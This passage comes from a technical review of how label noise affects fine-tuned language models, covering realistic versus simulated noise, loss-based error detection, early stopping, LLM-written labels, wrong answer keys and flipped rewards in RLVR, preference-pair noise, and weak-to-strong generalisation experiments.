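They tested all three on TweetNLP, a set of 1,827 tweets in which experts had labeled 26,435 tokens by part of speech. At each of eight noise levels from 0% to 20%, they fine-tuned DeBERTa and scored it on a clean test set and on one with the same kind of noise as the training data. The clean score is the model's true performance, and the noisy one is what a developer without expert labels would see.

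True performance stayed high under uniform and class-dependent noise, but it fell steadily as the more realistic kinds of human noise increased, while the measured score rose. With all the crowd's majority answers, about 20% of them wrong, measured accuracy was 89.3% and true accuracy was 82.0%.

Random errors in a test set make a good model look worse. In Chong and colleagues' IMDB experiment, with 5% injected noise, the true accuracy was 94.2% and the measured accuracy was 90.1%, close to what the formula for noisy test labels gives. The formula doesn't cover a model that has learned the crowd's mistakes. If the crowd also labelled the test set, the model is marked correct for repeating those mistakes, which can raise its score.

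### Finding wrong labels by their loss

Chong and colleagues also used the loss to find errors. They fine-tuned a model, computed its loss on each held-out example, and had people check the examples with the highest losses first. On IMDB, the checkers found problems with 909 of the top 1,310 reviews, compared with 541 of the 1,310 that confident learning had flagged in an earlier study. Most of the improvement came from replacing the earlier study's classifier, which only averaged word vectors, with a pre-trained language model. Adding confident learning's thresholds to the language model changed very little.

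The 909 figure is a generous count of label errors, though, because in 581 of those reviews the checkers rejected the recorded label without agreeing on a replacement. Only the other 328 had a clear correct answer.

Chong and colleagues also lowered a widely quoted estimate of label errors in the IMDB test set. In the earlier study, crowd workers had found 725 wrong labels among 1,310 flagged reviews, or at least 2.9% of the test set. Chong and colleagues found that those workers had spent about five seconds on each review and often disagreed. With screened workers, the count fell to 541, or about 2.2%.

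Ranking by loss works less well when the errors are realistic. Suppose a developer checks the examples with the highest loss, as many as there are wrong labels. On TweetNLP with 5% noise, mostly from dissenting workers, this found 66% of the errors, about 13 times as many as a random check would. On the crowd's majority answers it found 48%, little more than twice as many as a random check would, because 20% of those labels were wrong. Replacing the flagged labels hardly narrowed the gap between measured and true accuracy described in the previous section. Measured accuracy became 88.5%, and true accuracy was still 82.0%.

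Chong and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the losses of wrong and right labels are. This distance is the average amount by which the losses in one group would have to change to match those in the other.

| Kind of error | Distance on TweetNLP | Distance on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Class-dependent noise | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Dissenting label | 4.02 | – |
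| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | – |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | – |
| Real errors confirmed by checkers | – | 2.67 |

The real errors in IMDB are about as hard to distinguish from correct labels by loss as mistakes in the crowd's majority labels, though the two figures come from different tasks. The comparison also slightly favours simulated noise, because the checkers saw only reviews that a model had already flagged, which excluded errors with a low loss.

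Selecting examples by the loss of the model being trained also risks compounding errors, because a poor first selection teaches the model wrong labels and makes its next selection worse. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested this kind of selection on the TREC questions with uniform noise. Of the selected examples, 81% had correct labels at 20% noise and 60% did at 40% noise. Random selection would have given 80% and 60%. Zhu and colleagues had found that loss separates uniform errors from correct labels almost perfectly at early stopping, so the selection in this test probably came too late or used a poor threshold.

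Yuan and colleagues instead train two LoRA adapters on the same data. One can change freely only early in training, so it should learn mostly correct labels, while the other can do so only later, when memorisation begins. The method accepts a label as correct if its loss is lower under the first adapter than under the second. On TREC, more than 99% of the labels it accepted were correct at both noise levels. But the method learns to identify correct labels partly from examples where GPT-4o's label matches the recorded one, so it may do less well on tasks that are hard for GPT-4o.

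### Early stopping on noisy validation data

Early stopping usually still works well when the validation labels contain uniform noise. Zhu and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point on noisy instead of clean validation labels lowered the score on AG News by about 0.1 points at 40% noise, 0.6 at 60% and two at 70%.

Choosing between versions of a model with noisy validation labels becomes unreliable close to the majority limit. In a two-class task with 45% of the labels flipped, a true difference of ten points between two versions shrinks to one point. Zhu and colleagues' IMDB validation set has 3,754 reviews, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the wrong version can easily score higher by chance. *SaFER* (Qi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports a case on IMDB at 45% noise in which Co-Teaching stopped at a true accuracy of 52.5%, although it passed 70%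 at another point in the same run.

Their solution uses no labels. It tracks local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions the vectors around a text's vector spread in, calculated from the distances to its nearest neighbours. In many networks this number falls while the model learns general patterns and reaches a low point before the model starts to memorise, so the program stops there. With a further stage of training that doesn't rely on labels alone, their method reached 82.5% on IMDB at 45% noise, compared with 77.8% for plain BERT.

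No stopping rule can solve the problem of errors that depend on the text. The validation labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, so the validation score keeps improving as the model learns them. Clean validation labels would hardly help, because there may be no good epoch at which to stop. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska and colleagues chose the best epoch using the clean test set, which gives the largest gain any stopping rule could achieve. This raised F1 by only 0.7 points on average across the six kinds of real error.

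Clean data helped far more than any of the six noise-handling methods tested, the best of which raised the average score by 1.7 points. Training only on the sentences whose labels were all correct raised the average by 10 points, even though it discarded up to 62% of the sentences. Developers could do this only if they already knew where the errors were, but the researchers also tested a more practical method. After training on the noisy set, they continued for five epochs on 100 correctly labelled sentences, which raised the average by 6.4 points.

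Many weak supervision methods use a clean validation set for early stopping and tuning. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that without one, the tested methods did no better than the weak labels themselves. With more than ten clean examples per class, fine-tuning directly on those examples beat the specialised methods on most datasets. A developer with a few hundred trusted labels should probably fine-tune on them directly.

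### Labels written by language models

GPT-3.5 produced the noisiest labels in *NoiseBench*, with a noise level of about 45%, but newer models do much better. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B label four name-finding datasets with several kinds of prompt. The best labels for the *NoiseBench* sentences had a noise level of 15%.

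Even when labels improve, their quality still limits the model trained on them. The table compares the labelling model's F1 score on the test sentences with the scores of XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned on that model's labels and on clean labels.

| Dataset | Labelling model | Fine-tuned on its labels | Fine-tuned on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 kinds of name) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
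| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small model always scored within about three points of its labeller, and 9 to 17 points below what it could have reached with clean labels. If the labeller's errors had been random, the small model should have scored well above the labeller. BERT did so on AG News, where it classified 85% of the test articles correctly after training on labels that were 70% wrong.

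The researchers then compared the two models' mistakes on the test sentences. Of the names that the fine-tuned model missed, 79% were at places where the labelling model had also made an error. The share was 81% for names with partly wrong boundaries, 63% for invented names and 55% for names of the wrong type. These are shares of the fine-tuned model's errors, so they don't mean that it repeated 80% of the labelling model's mistakes. Some overlap would occur even if the fine-tuned model had inherited no errors, because the same sentences are hard for both models. A model trained on clean labels would show how much, but the study does not report that comparison.

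The kind of error varied with the dataset and the prompt. Missed names were the largest group in BC5CDR for every set of labels, while in *NoiseBench* one prompt led mostly to names labelled with the wrong type and another mostly to invented names. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik therefore changed the loss according to the error they expected. If they expected mostly missed names, for example, they left a word labelled as belonging to no name out of the loss when the model's prediction differed from that label and the model's confidence was below a threshold fitted to the training data.

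The best version for each dataset raised a small encoder's F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points on average. Applying one threshold to every kind of disagreement often lowered the scores. Leaving out every wrongly labelled word would have brought the score close to that of training on clean labels, but this requires knowing which labels are wrong. Most of the loss could therefore still be recovered. A developer also needs a small sample of correct labels to find out which kind of error dominates.

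Classification gives similar results. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, used SemEval, a small dataset in which a model picks which of nine relations links two things mentioned in a sentence. Llama-3-70b got 47.5% of the test sentences right, and a BERT model trained on its labels got 51.6%. BERT did better when half of the labels were flipped uniformly (65.1%) or by a program that took the text into account (59.8%). It did worse (41.0%) when half the labels in each class were moved to one fixed wrong class, the limit for single-flip noise.

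Llama's labels may have been slightly noisier than the simulated ones, which would explain a little of the difference. On three other tasks, BERT trained on Llama's labels had an accuracy within three points of Llama's own.

Ye and colleagues correct the classifier's predictions after training. Their program first sets aside examples whose vectors stayed unusually far from others with the same label during training, because these are the most likely to be mislabelled. It then lists possible true labels for each text, based on the labels of similar texts among the remaining examples. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data step by step, then learns to recover the true label from the text and its recorded label. This raised BERT's accuracy on SemEval from 51.6% to 64.3%, and by about 7 points on average across all the tests with labels from language models. If the labelling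 model makes the same mistake on a group of similar texts, the neighbours' labels will be wrong too, so the method probably helps least with the most systematic errors.

A stronger labelling model will remove some of this noise, but perhaps not all of it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates a labelling model's own errors from those caused by ambiguity in the task. One of its four tasks is to rate, on a three-level scale, how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. A more advanced model made fewer errors of its own, but the errors due to ambiguity changed by less than 1% on every task. Better prompts had the same limited effect.

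### Why researchers still inject noise

A large disadvantage of real noise is that experimenters can't set its level freely. In the Hausa data, 50.4% of the labels are wrong, and testing a level of 10% or 30% would mean changing something else too. *NoiseBench* has levels from 5.5% to 45.6%, but each comes from a different source, so a curve through them would mix the effect of more errors with the effect of replacing experts with GPT-3.5. Varying the prompt, as in the 2026 study of language-model labels, produces several levels from the same model but also changes the kind of error.

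Noise from dissenting annotators comes closest to solving this, but the method requires at least two answers per item, and the annotators' actual disagreements limit the noise level. The limit was about 20% for the crowd's majority answers on TweetNLP. With a dataset that has both real and corrected labels, such as *AlleNoise*, the experimenter can set any noise level below the dataset's own by correcting a random share of the mistakes. Going above the 15% noise in *AlleNoise* requires simulated errors.

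Using a model to generate realistic errors also has a drawback. Chong and colleagues cite a warning by Algan and Ulusoy that noise made this way may favour models similar to the one that produced it.

An experimenter who has real errors at one noise level can use them to correct a simulated sweep, by training once on the real errors and comparing the two results at that level. In *AlleNoise* this comparison would show that uniform noise at 15% understates the loss by about 8 points. The correction holds only near that level. In *NoiseBench* the gap between real and uniform noise was 4 points for the experts' labels and 27 for GPT-3.5's, so a single comparison at a low noise level would badly underestimate the damage at a high one.

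## Wrong answer keys and flipped preferences in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to write the reference answer, so a wrong reference teaches it something false. Reinforcement learning uses the reference only to grade answers that the model has written itself. A wrong reference does harm by causing grading errors, and researchers disagree about how much these errors matter.

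### How a wrong reference becomes a wrong reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers the same question several times. A program extracts the final result from each attempt, compares it with the answer key, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, the strength and direction of the push depend on each attempt's advantage:

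advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the right answer is 24 and the model answers 24, 24, 24 and 18. With the right key, each 24 has an advantage of +0.58 and the 18 has −1.73. If the key wrongly lists 18, the signs reverse and training reinforces the wrong answer. If the key wrongly lists 31, all four attempts get a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.

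*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. In supervised fine-tuning, every wrong label adds to the loss, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an inactive label only wastes the model's attempts at that problem.

### False positives, false negatives and J

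Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a faulty reward by two rates. The false-positive rate, δFP, is the share of wrong answers that get a reward of 1. The false-negative rate, δFN, is the share of right answers that get 0. Together they give

J = 1 − (δFP + δFN)

J is the share of right answers that get the reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. If a program flips 40% of rewards, 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers get the reward, so J is 0.2.

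The table adds two real checkers that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The figures come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

| Source of the errors | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of rewards flipped | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 40% of rewards flipped | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
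| 50% of rewards flipped | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as checker | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Rad and colleagues derived how the share p of wrong answers to a question changes during GRPO training:

rate of change of p = −c × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here c is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For any positive J, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, p does not change, and if J is negative, the model ends up giving only wrong answers. As long as J stays positive, noise therefore changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. With 40% of rewards flipped, learning is about five times slower than with clean rewards when half the answers are wrong, and about eight times slower when a tenth are. The model must also sometimes give a right answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

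Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But Gupta and Joshi report different scores at the same J. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that when 80% of answers are wrong, false positives make the rewards vary more, which raises σ and slows learning by nearly half.

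### The claim that wrong answers hardly matter

Two papers from mid-2025 made RLVR look tolerant of noise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on answer keys meant to be entirely wrong. They had the model answer each training question 64 times, took its most common answer as the label, and kept only the questions where that label was marked wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 24.1 points with the wrong keys and 29.1 points with the right ones. Rewarding any attempt that put an answer in the required box, right or wrong, raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

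Shao and colleagues suggested that many of the wrong labels were close to the correct answers, so matching them still required mostly sound reasoning. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from the wrong answer keys, and some got worse.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards instead of changing the answer keys. For a chosen share of questions, every wrong attempt was rewarded and right ones received nothing. Qwen-2.5-7B's peak score on MATH-500 was 72.0% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% flipped, the model did not learn, as J = 0 would predict.

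The starting scores in both papers may be unreliable. Lv and colleagues report about 5% for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH-500, while Shao and colleagues report 41.6% for what appears to be the same model. Much of the 67-point gain with noisy rewards therefore probably came from the model learning to present its answers in a form that the program could read. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them understated the starting model's accuracy. In quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the starting model under a proper evaluation. Understated starting scores affect the claimed gains but not the gap between noisy and clean training, since both start from the same model.

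### Rechecking the "100% wrong" dataset

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 20 answer keys that Shao and colleagues had counted as wrong and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the official key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation.

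Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each question, and a symbolic checker and a language-model judge compared each supposedly wrong label with that list. They inspected samples of the judge's decisions and found no errors in the last 100, which still allows an error rate of up to 3%. The process removed 16.4% of the questions and left 12,769. GPT-5 Pro may have listed some wrong answers as valid, so a few of the discarded labels were probably wrong, but discarding them made the set smaller without adding correct labels to it.

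The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. Either the first inspection used a looser standard for correctness, or the cleaned set still contains some correct labels. In the second case, wrong keys do more damage than Zhu and Kang measured.

After training on the cleaned set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training with correct answer keys. It scored 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, both American competitions. Training that rewarded only the answer format did about as well as training on the cleaned set, or better by up to 5.6 points. The model still improved on its starting score, but apparently by learning how to present an answer. When Zhu and Kang allowed it several attempts per problem,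 it solved fewer problems than the starting model did.

Training on wrong answer keys can make a model worse. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. Most of these keys should have no effect, but a few will match an attempt by luck. A single rewarded attempt in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, so these rare matches produce large updates in arbitrary directions. This may explain the drop, though Zhu and Kang did not test it.

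Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, the question-to-SQL benchmark, and corrected errors in 372 of them (62%). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. Training on the corrected labels raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a test set whose errors had also been corrected. This is the best evidence in the dispute, because the errors were real and the texts, models and settings stayed the same.

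### Checking the labels marked wrong

Flipping a "positive" label to "negative" makes it wrong, provided the original label was right. A free-form answer that doesn't match the key may still be correct, because the key may be incomplete or the comparison too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit which found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a checker were correct. A dataset built from rejected answers can therefore have a nominal noise level of 100% but a much lower actual one. In Shao and colleagues' dataset, the actual level was at most about 84%.

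The remedy is to check the supposedly wrong labels as carefully as the right ones, and to report the share that passes. Two control runs also help interpret the result, one that rewards only the format and one that rewards at random. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families.

### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the contradictions disappear once the kinds of error are separated. Random errors, which depend on neither the question nor the attempt, mostly slow training down. The wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments are systematic because they come from the model's own mistakes. The drop in test scores grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, averaged over five mathematics tests.

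The measured losses are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues report a loss of 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, which they call robust. Zhu and Kang, who call noise destructive, report a loss of about three points on the same test with 50% wrong answer keys. The models and algorithms differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

The two kinds of noise differ at 50%, where flips stopped learning but wrong keys did not. A flipped question rewards every wrong answer, while a wrong key rewards only the one that matches it. Suppose half the keys are wrong, the model is equally accurate on all questions, and a tenth of its wrong answers on questions with wrong keys match the key. Then δFN is 50%, δFP is 5%, and J is 0.45, whereas 50% flips give J = 0.

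That average doesn't show what happens on questions with wrong keys, where a right answer never gets a reward and J is −0.1. The model can improve on these questions only through what it learns from those with correct keys.

The effect of flipped labels also depends on whether whole questions or single attempts are flipped. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single attempts to have little effect. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), training Qwen3 8B to write programs, found nearly the opposite in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Flipping whole groups of attempts lowered performance by at most about one point up to 20% noise and about two at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping just 10% of single attempts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In GRPO, if all eight attempts at a question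 are right, flipping the whole group gives eight zeros and no update, while flipping one attempt makes that right answer look worse than the other seven.

The effect of label noise also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries no information. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. The revised version of their paper attributes this to clipping, a cap on how far one update can change the probability of an attempt, which happens to favour habits the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math, the habit is reasoning in Python-like code, which is associated with better answers in that model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly found that random rewards can improve a model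 that already shows useful behaviour in response to the prompt.

Qwen's results on MATH-500 may also be inflated because the model had probably seen many of the problems in pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random and wrong-answer rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on this test but barely changed or lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's. Gupta and Joshi add that the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for the Llama model.

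Training settings explain some of the remaining disagreement. In one study the survey covers, El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed number of passes, without clipping, and with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the point where training settles depends on J, so training longer may not close the gap. Restoring clipping recovered about six points.

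The evidence for all these explanations is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Replacing suspect keys during training

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called Online Label Refinement (OLR). It relies on a pattern like BERT's, in which accuracy early in training rises almost as fast on questions with wrong keys as on those with right ones, because what the model learns from the right keys carries over. In every pass, OLR records the most common answer among the model's attempts at each question. After about five passes, it replaces the key with that answer if the share of attempts giving the answer has been rising and the answer has been the most common one in more passes than any other.

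They tested OLR on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, they replaced answer keys with strings the model was unlikely to write, and for active noise, they used wrong answers the model produced during training. The table shows average percentage accuracy over six mathematics tests. The model scored 24.8% before training.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, GRPO alone | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO alone | Active, with OLR |
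|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR helped at every noise level, by an average of 3.6 points with inactive noise and 3.9 with active noise. Under active noise, it added 5.8 points at 10%, 1.7 at 30% and 6.4 at 50%. Chance probably explains part of this variation, so these gains are not a reliable way to rank the noise levels. At 90% active noise, even with OLR, the model ended about where it had started.

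Small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss, scored only 18.1 at 50% active noise, compared with 35.5 for plain GRPO. In RLVR, a low loss often means that all attempts at a question got the same reward, so it is weak evidence that the answer key is correct.

OLR's theory assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. Shao and colleagues used the model's most common answer as each wrong key, which violates this assumption. OLR would probably confirm the wrong key on those questions. Zhu and Kang found a similar limit in a method that corrects rewards for known noise rates. Even with the true rates, it did not reliably outperform plain GRPO.

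### Flipped preference pairs

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers collect preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a person's choice of the better one. They either train a reward model to score responses as people would, or train the language model directly to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. The label is the person's choice, so experimenters simulate noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share η of the pairs.

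This is a two-class problem with a limit of 50%. In the usual model, people prefer response A to response B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If a fraction η of preference pairs is swapped at random, the formula for uniform noise gives a probability of η + (1 − 2η)p that the recorded label favors A, where p is the probability before swapping. The factor 1 − 2η is J when flips are equally likely in both directions. Suppose people prefer A 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Swapping 20% of pairs reduces A's share of recorded wins to 74% and the apparent gap to 1.0. Swapping 40% reduces the gap to 0.3. The better response still scores higher, but the reward model separates good responses from bad ones less clearly.

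Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, injected noise into preference data for summarisation and dialogue. They found that a ten-percentage-point increase in noise could lower the trained model's win rate by 30 percentage points. This drop is steeper than one would expect from the shrinking score gap alone, since ten points of noise lower the factor 1 − 2η by only 0.2. Discarding pairs in which a model had little confidence helped against some types of noise.

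Lv and colleagues found more tolerance. They varied the accuracy of the reward models, which were trained on people's judgements of paired responses, rather than swapping pairs. In head-to-head comparisons, Qwen-2.5-7B trained with a 75%-accurate reward model lost by a net four points to the same model trained with an 85%-accurate one. With a 65%-accurate reward model, the deficit was 25 points. The less accurate reward models also gave scores that varied less, so their errors may not be the only cause of the deficits.

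A 2026 study by Li, Kethireddy and Das tested label noise that depends on features of the options people compare. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, this noise badly degraded a leading noise-robust method in some settings, and a method with no protection against noise often did better. The study concerns preference-based reinforcement learning, where much of the work involves simulated robots, so the result may not carry over to language models.

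## What a noise test shows about generalisation

A fine-tuned model generalises if what it learned carries over to cases it has not seen. Researchers who inject label noise and measure a small drop in performance often conclude that their method generalises well despite the noise. "Generalises" can mean at least five things here, and each needs a different experiment.

| What the result should carry over to | What the experimenter has to change |
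|---|---|
| New texts from the same source | Only the texts; the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples |
| Other datasets | The source of the test texts, for example from film reviews to product reviews |
| Other kinds of noise | The rule or labeller that produces the wrong labels |
| Other models and sizes | The pre-trained model, its size or the way of fine-tuning it |
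| Behaviour outside the task | The questions, so that they have nothing to do with the training data |

The basic experiment covers only new texts from the same source.

### From a small loss to "robust"

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The score on a clean test set falls little as the noise level rises.
2. The injected noise stands for the errors in real training data.
3. The test set stands for the texts that the model will meet in use.
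4. The score captures what the noise changed.
5. Therefore the method is robust to label noise.

The experiment shows only that the score fell slightly. Experimenters seldom state the other premises needed to draw a conclusion about generalisation, and there is fairly strong evidence against each of them.

### How small the fall is

A small loss at one noise level is weak evidence about the loss at another. Khan and Misri's *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* reports a loss of 0.2 points at 10% uniform noise and 8.7 points at 40%, where linear extrapolation from the first figure would have predicted about 0.8.

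The size of the loss also depends on how many hard examples the test set contains. In the same study, the first correct answers lost to noise were those the clean model had been least confident about. A test set of mostly easy items would therefore show a smaller loss from the same training data.

An average can also hide damage to one task. Khan and Misri's 1,065 test items cover seven tasks, and the smallest has 42 items, so each item there is worth 2.4 points. On the smaller tasks, a new seed alone could change the score by up to about five points, so a serious loss could easily go unnoticed.

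### The same error rate with different effects

On *NoiseBench*, uniform noise understated the damage from real errors by about 17 points. That comparison used labels from people, rules and GPT-3.5. A study of labels from weaker models shows more directly why the error rate alone does not determine the outcome.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They meant this as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model, the student, recovers:

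share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the larger model, the student, after training on correct labels. A share of 0 means the student closed none of the gap between its supervisor's score and the ceiling, and a share of 1 means the wrong labels did not lower its score. When trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Students recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

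In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compare random errors with systematic ones. They started from correct labels and flipped as many as the small model got wrong. They chose the flips at random, on the longest texts, on the shortest texts, or on the texts about which the large model was least or most sure. Although every set had the same error rate, the results varied widely. A student model trained on random flips often kept improving throughout training. One trained on flips on the longest texts soon learned to copy the errors. One trained on the small model's own errors often did well at first and then began to copy them.

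Burns and colleagues isolated the cause in a simpler experiment on science questions, training only linear classifiers on vectors from a fixed model. The supervisor used some of the entries in each vector and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made, and it barely beat the supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with random label flips at the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

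Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case by adding a sentence stating the weak label to every prompt. The students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the unmodified tasks. The deciding factor is therefore whether the student can predict the errors from the text. Random flips are the easiest case, and they are also unlike human mistakes, as Burns and colleagues warn.

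Later work supports this. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a version of it for students that learn linearly and use squared loss. In the main case, the student's error is

student's error = error with clean labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

In their example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This happens if, for instance, the supervisors' error has one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student would have an error of 2 with clean labels. A student that can represent only the small part has an error of 3, and one that can represent only the large part has an error of 6. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so the result can guide expectations for that case but doesn't prove what will happen.

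*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested the idea with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. The students started at 75.1% accuracy on average, and their supervisors scored 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students to 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for training on correct labels. The gain was larger when the two models made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between their similarity and the gain. Differences in accuracy accounted for much of this correlation, which weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap.

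Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, labels from a strong model may contain fewer errors, but another strong model trained on them will be less able to correct the errors that remain. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes one remedy, a small predictor that uses the labelling model's internal vectors to estimate whether each label is correct and keeps only those it rates likely to be correct.

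A test with uniform noise can overstate the harm that real label errors do. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) studied how well image classifiers recognise inputs unlike anything in their training data. At a fixed noise rate, different kinds of label noise gave similar accuracy, but uniform noise tended to damage this ability more than class-dependent noise or real errors did. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this difference.

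### Test texts from elsewhere

Most noise tests use test examples from the same source as the training examples. Khan and Misri acknowledge this limitation and ran no test on real traffic. Gunel and colleagues tested transfer to other datasets, but only with models fine-tuned on clean data, so their results do not show whether robustness to noise transfers.

Label noise can reverse the relation between a model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on shifted data. In one experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks sorted handwritten digits into those below five and the rest, and each digit had a colour that was weakly linked to its recorded label. In the shifted test set, that link was weaker and the labels were clean. At low noise, networks that did better on the training distribution also did better on the shifted one, but at high noise this relation reversed.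 Choosing a high-noise network by its usual validation score would therefore have favoured those that did worse on the shifted test set.

The same reversal appeared in a collection of satellite images, but only when the networks trained until they had completely fitted the noisy labels. The reversal is therefore less likely in a language model that trains for two or three epochs. Both experiments used images, not text.

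Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, report what looks like strong evidence of robustness across datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on Amazon reviews, once with correct star ratings and once with deliberately wrong ones, and tested both versions on other tasks. The wrong labels seemed to do no harm:

| Test set | Untuned model | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
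|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart product reviews | 63.6% | 15.9% | 16.8% |
| IMDB film reviews | 51.5% | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 9.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% |

These scores are too low to show robustness, because wrong labels cannot destroy a skill that did not transfer even after training on correct labels. IMDB has two equally common classes, so both fine-tuned models did no better than guessing. About 81% of the Flipkart reviews are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have scored five times as high as either model.

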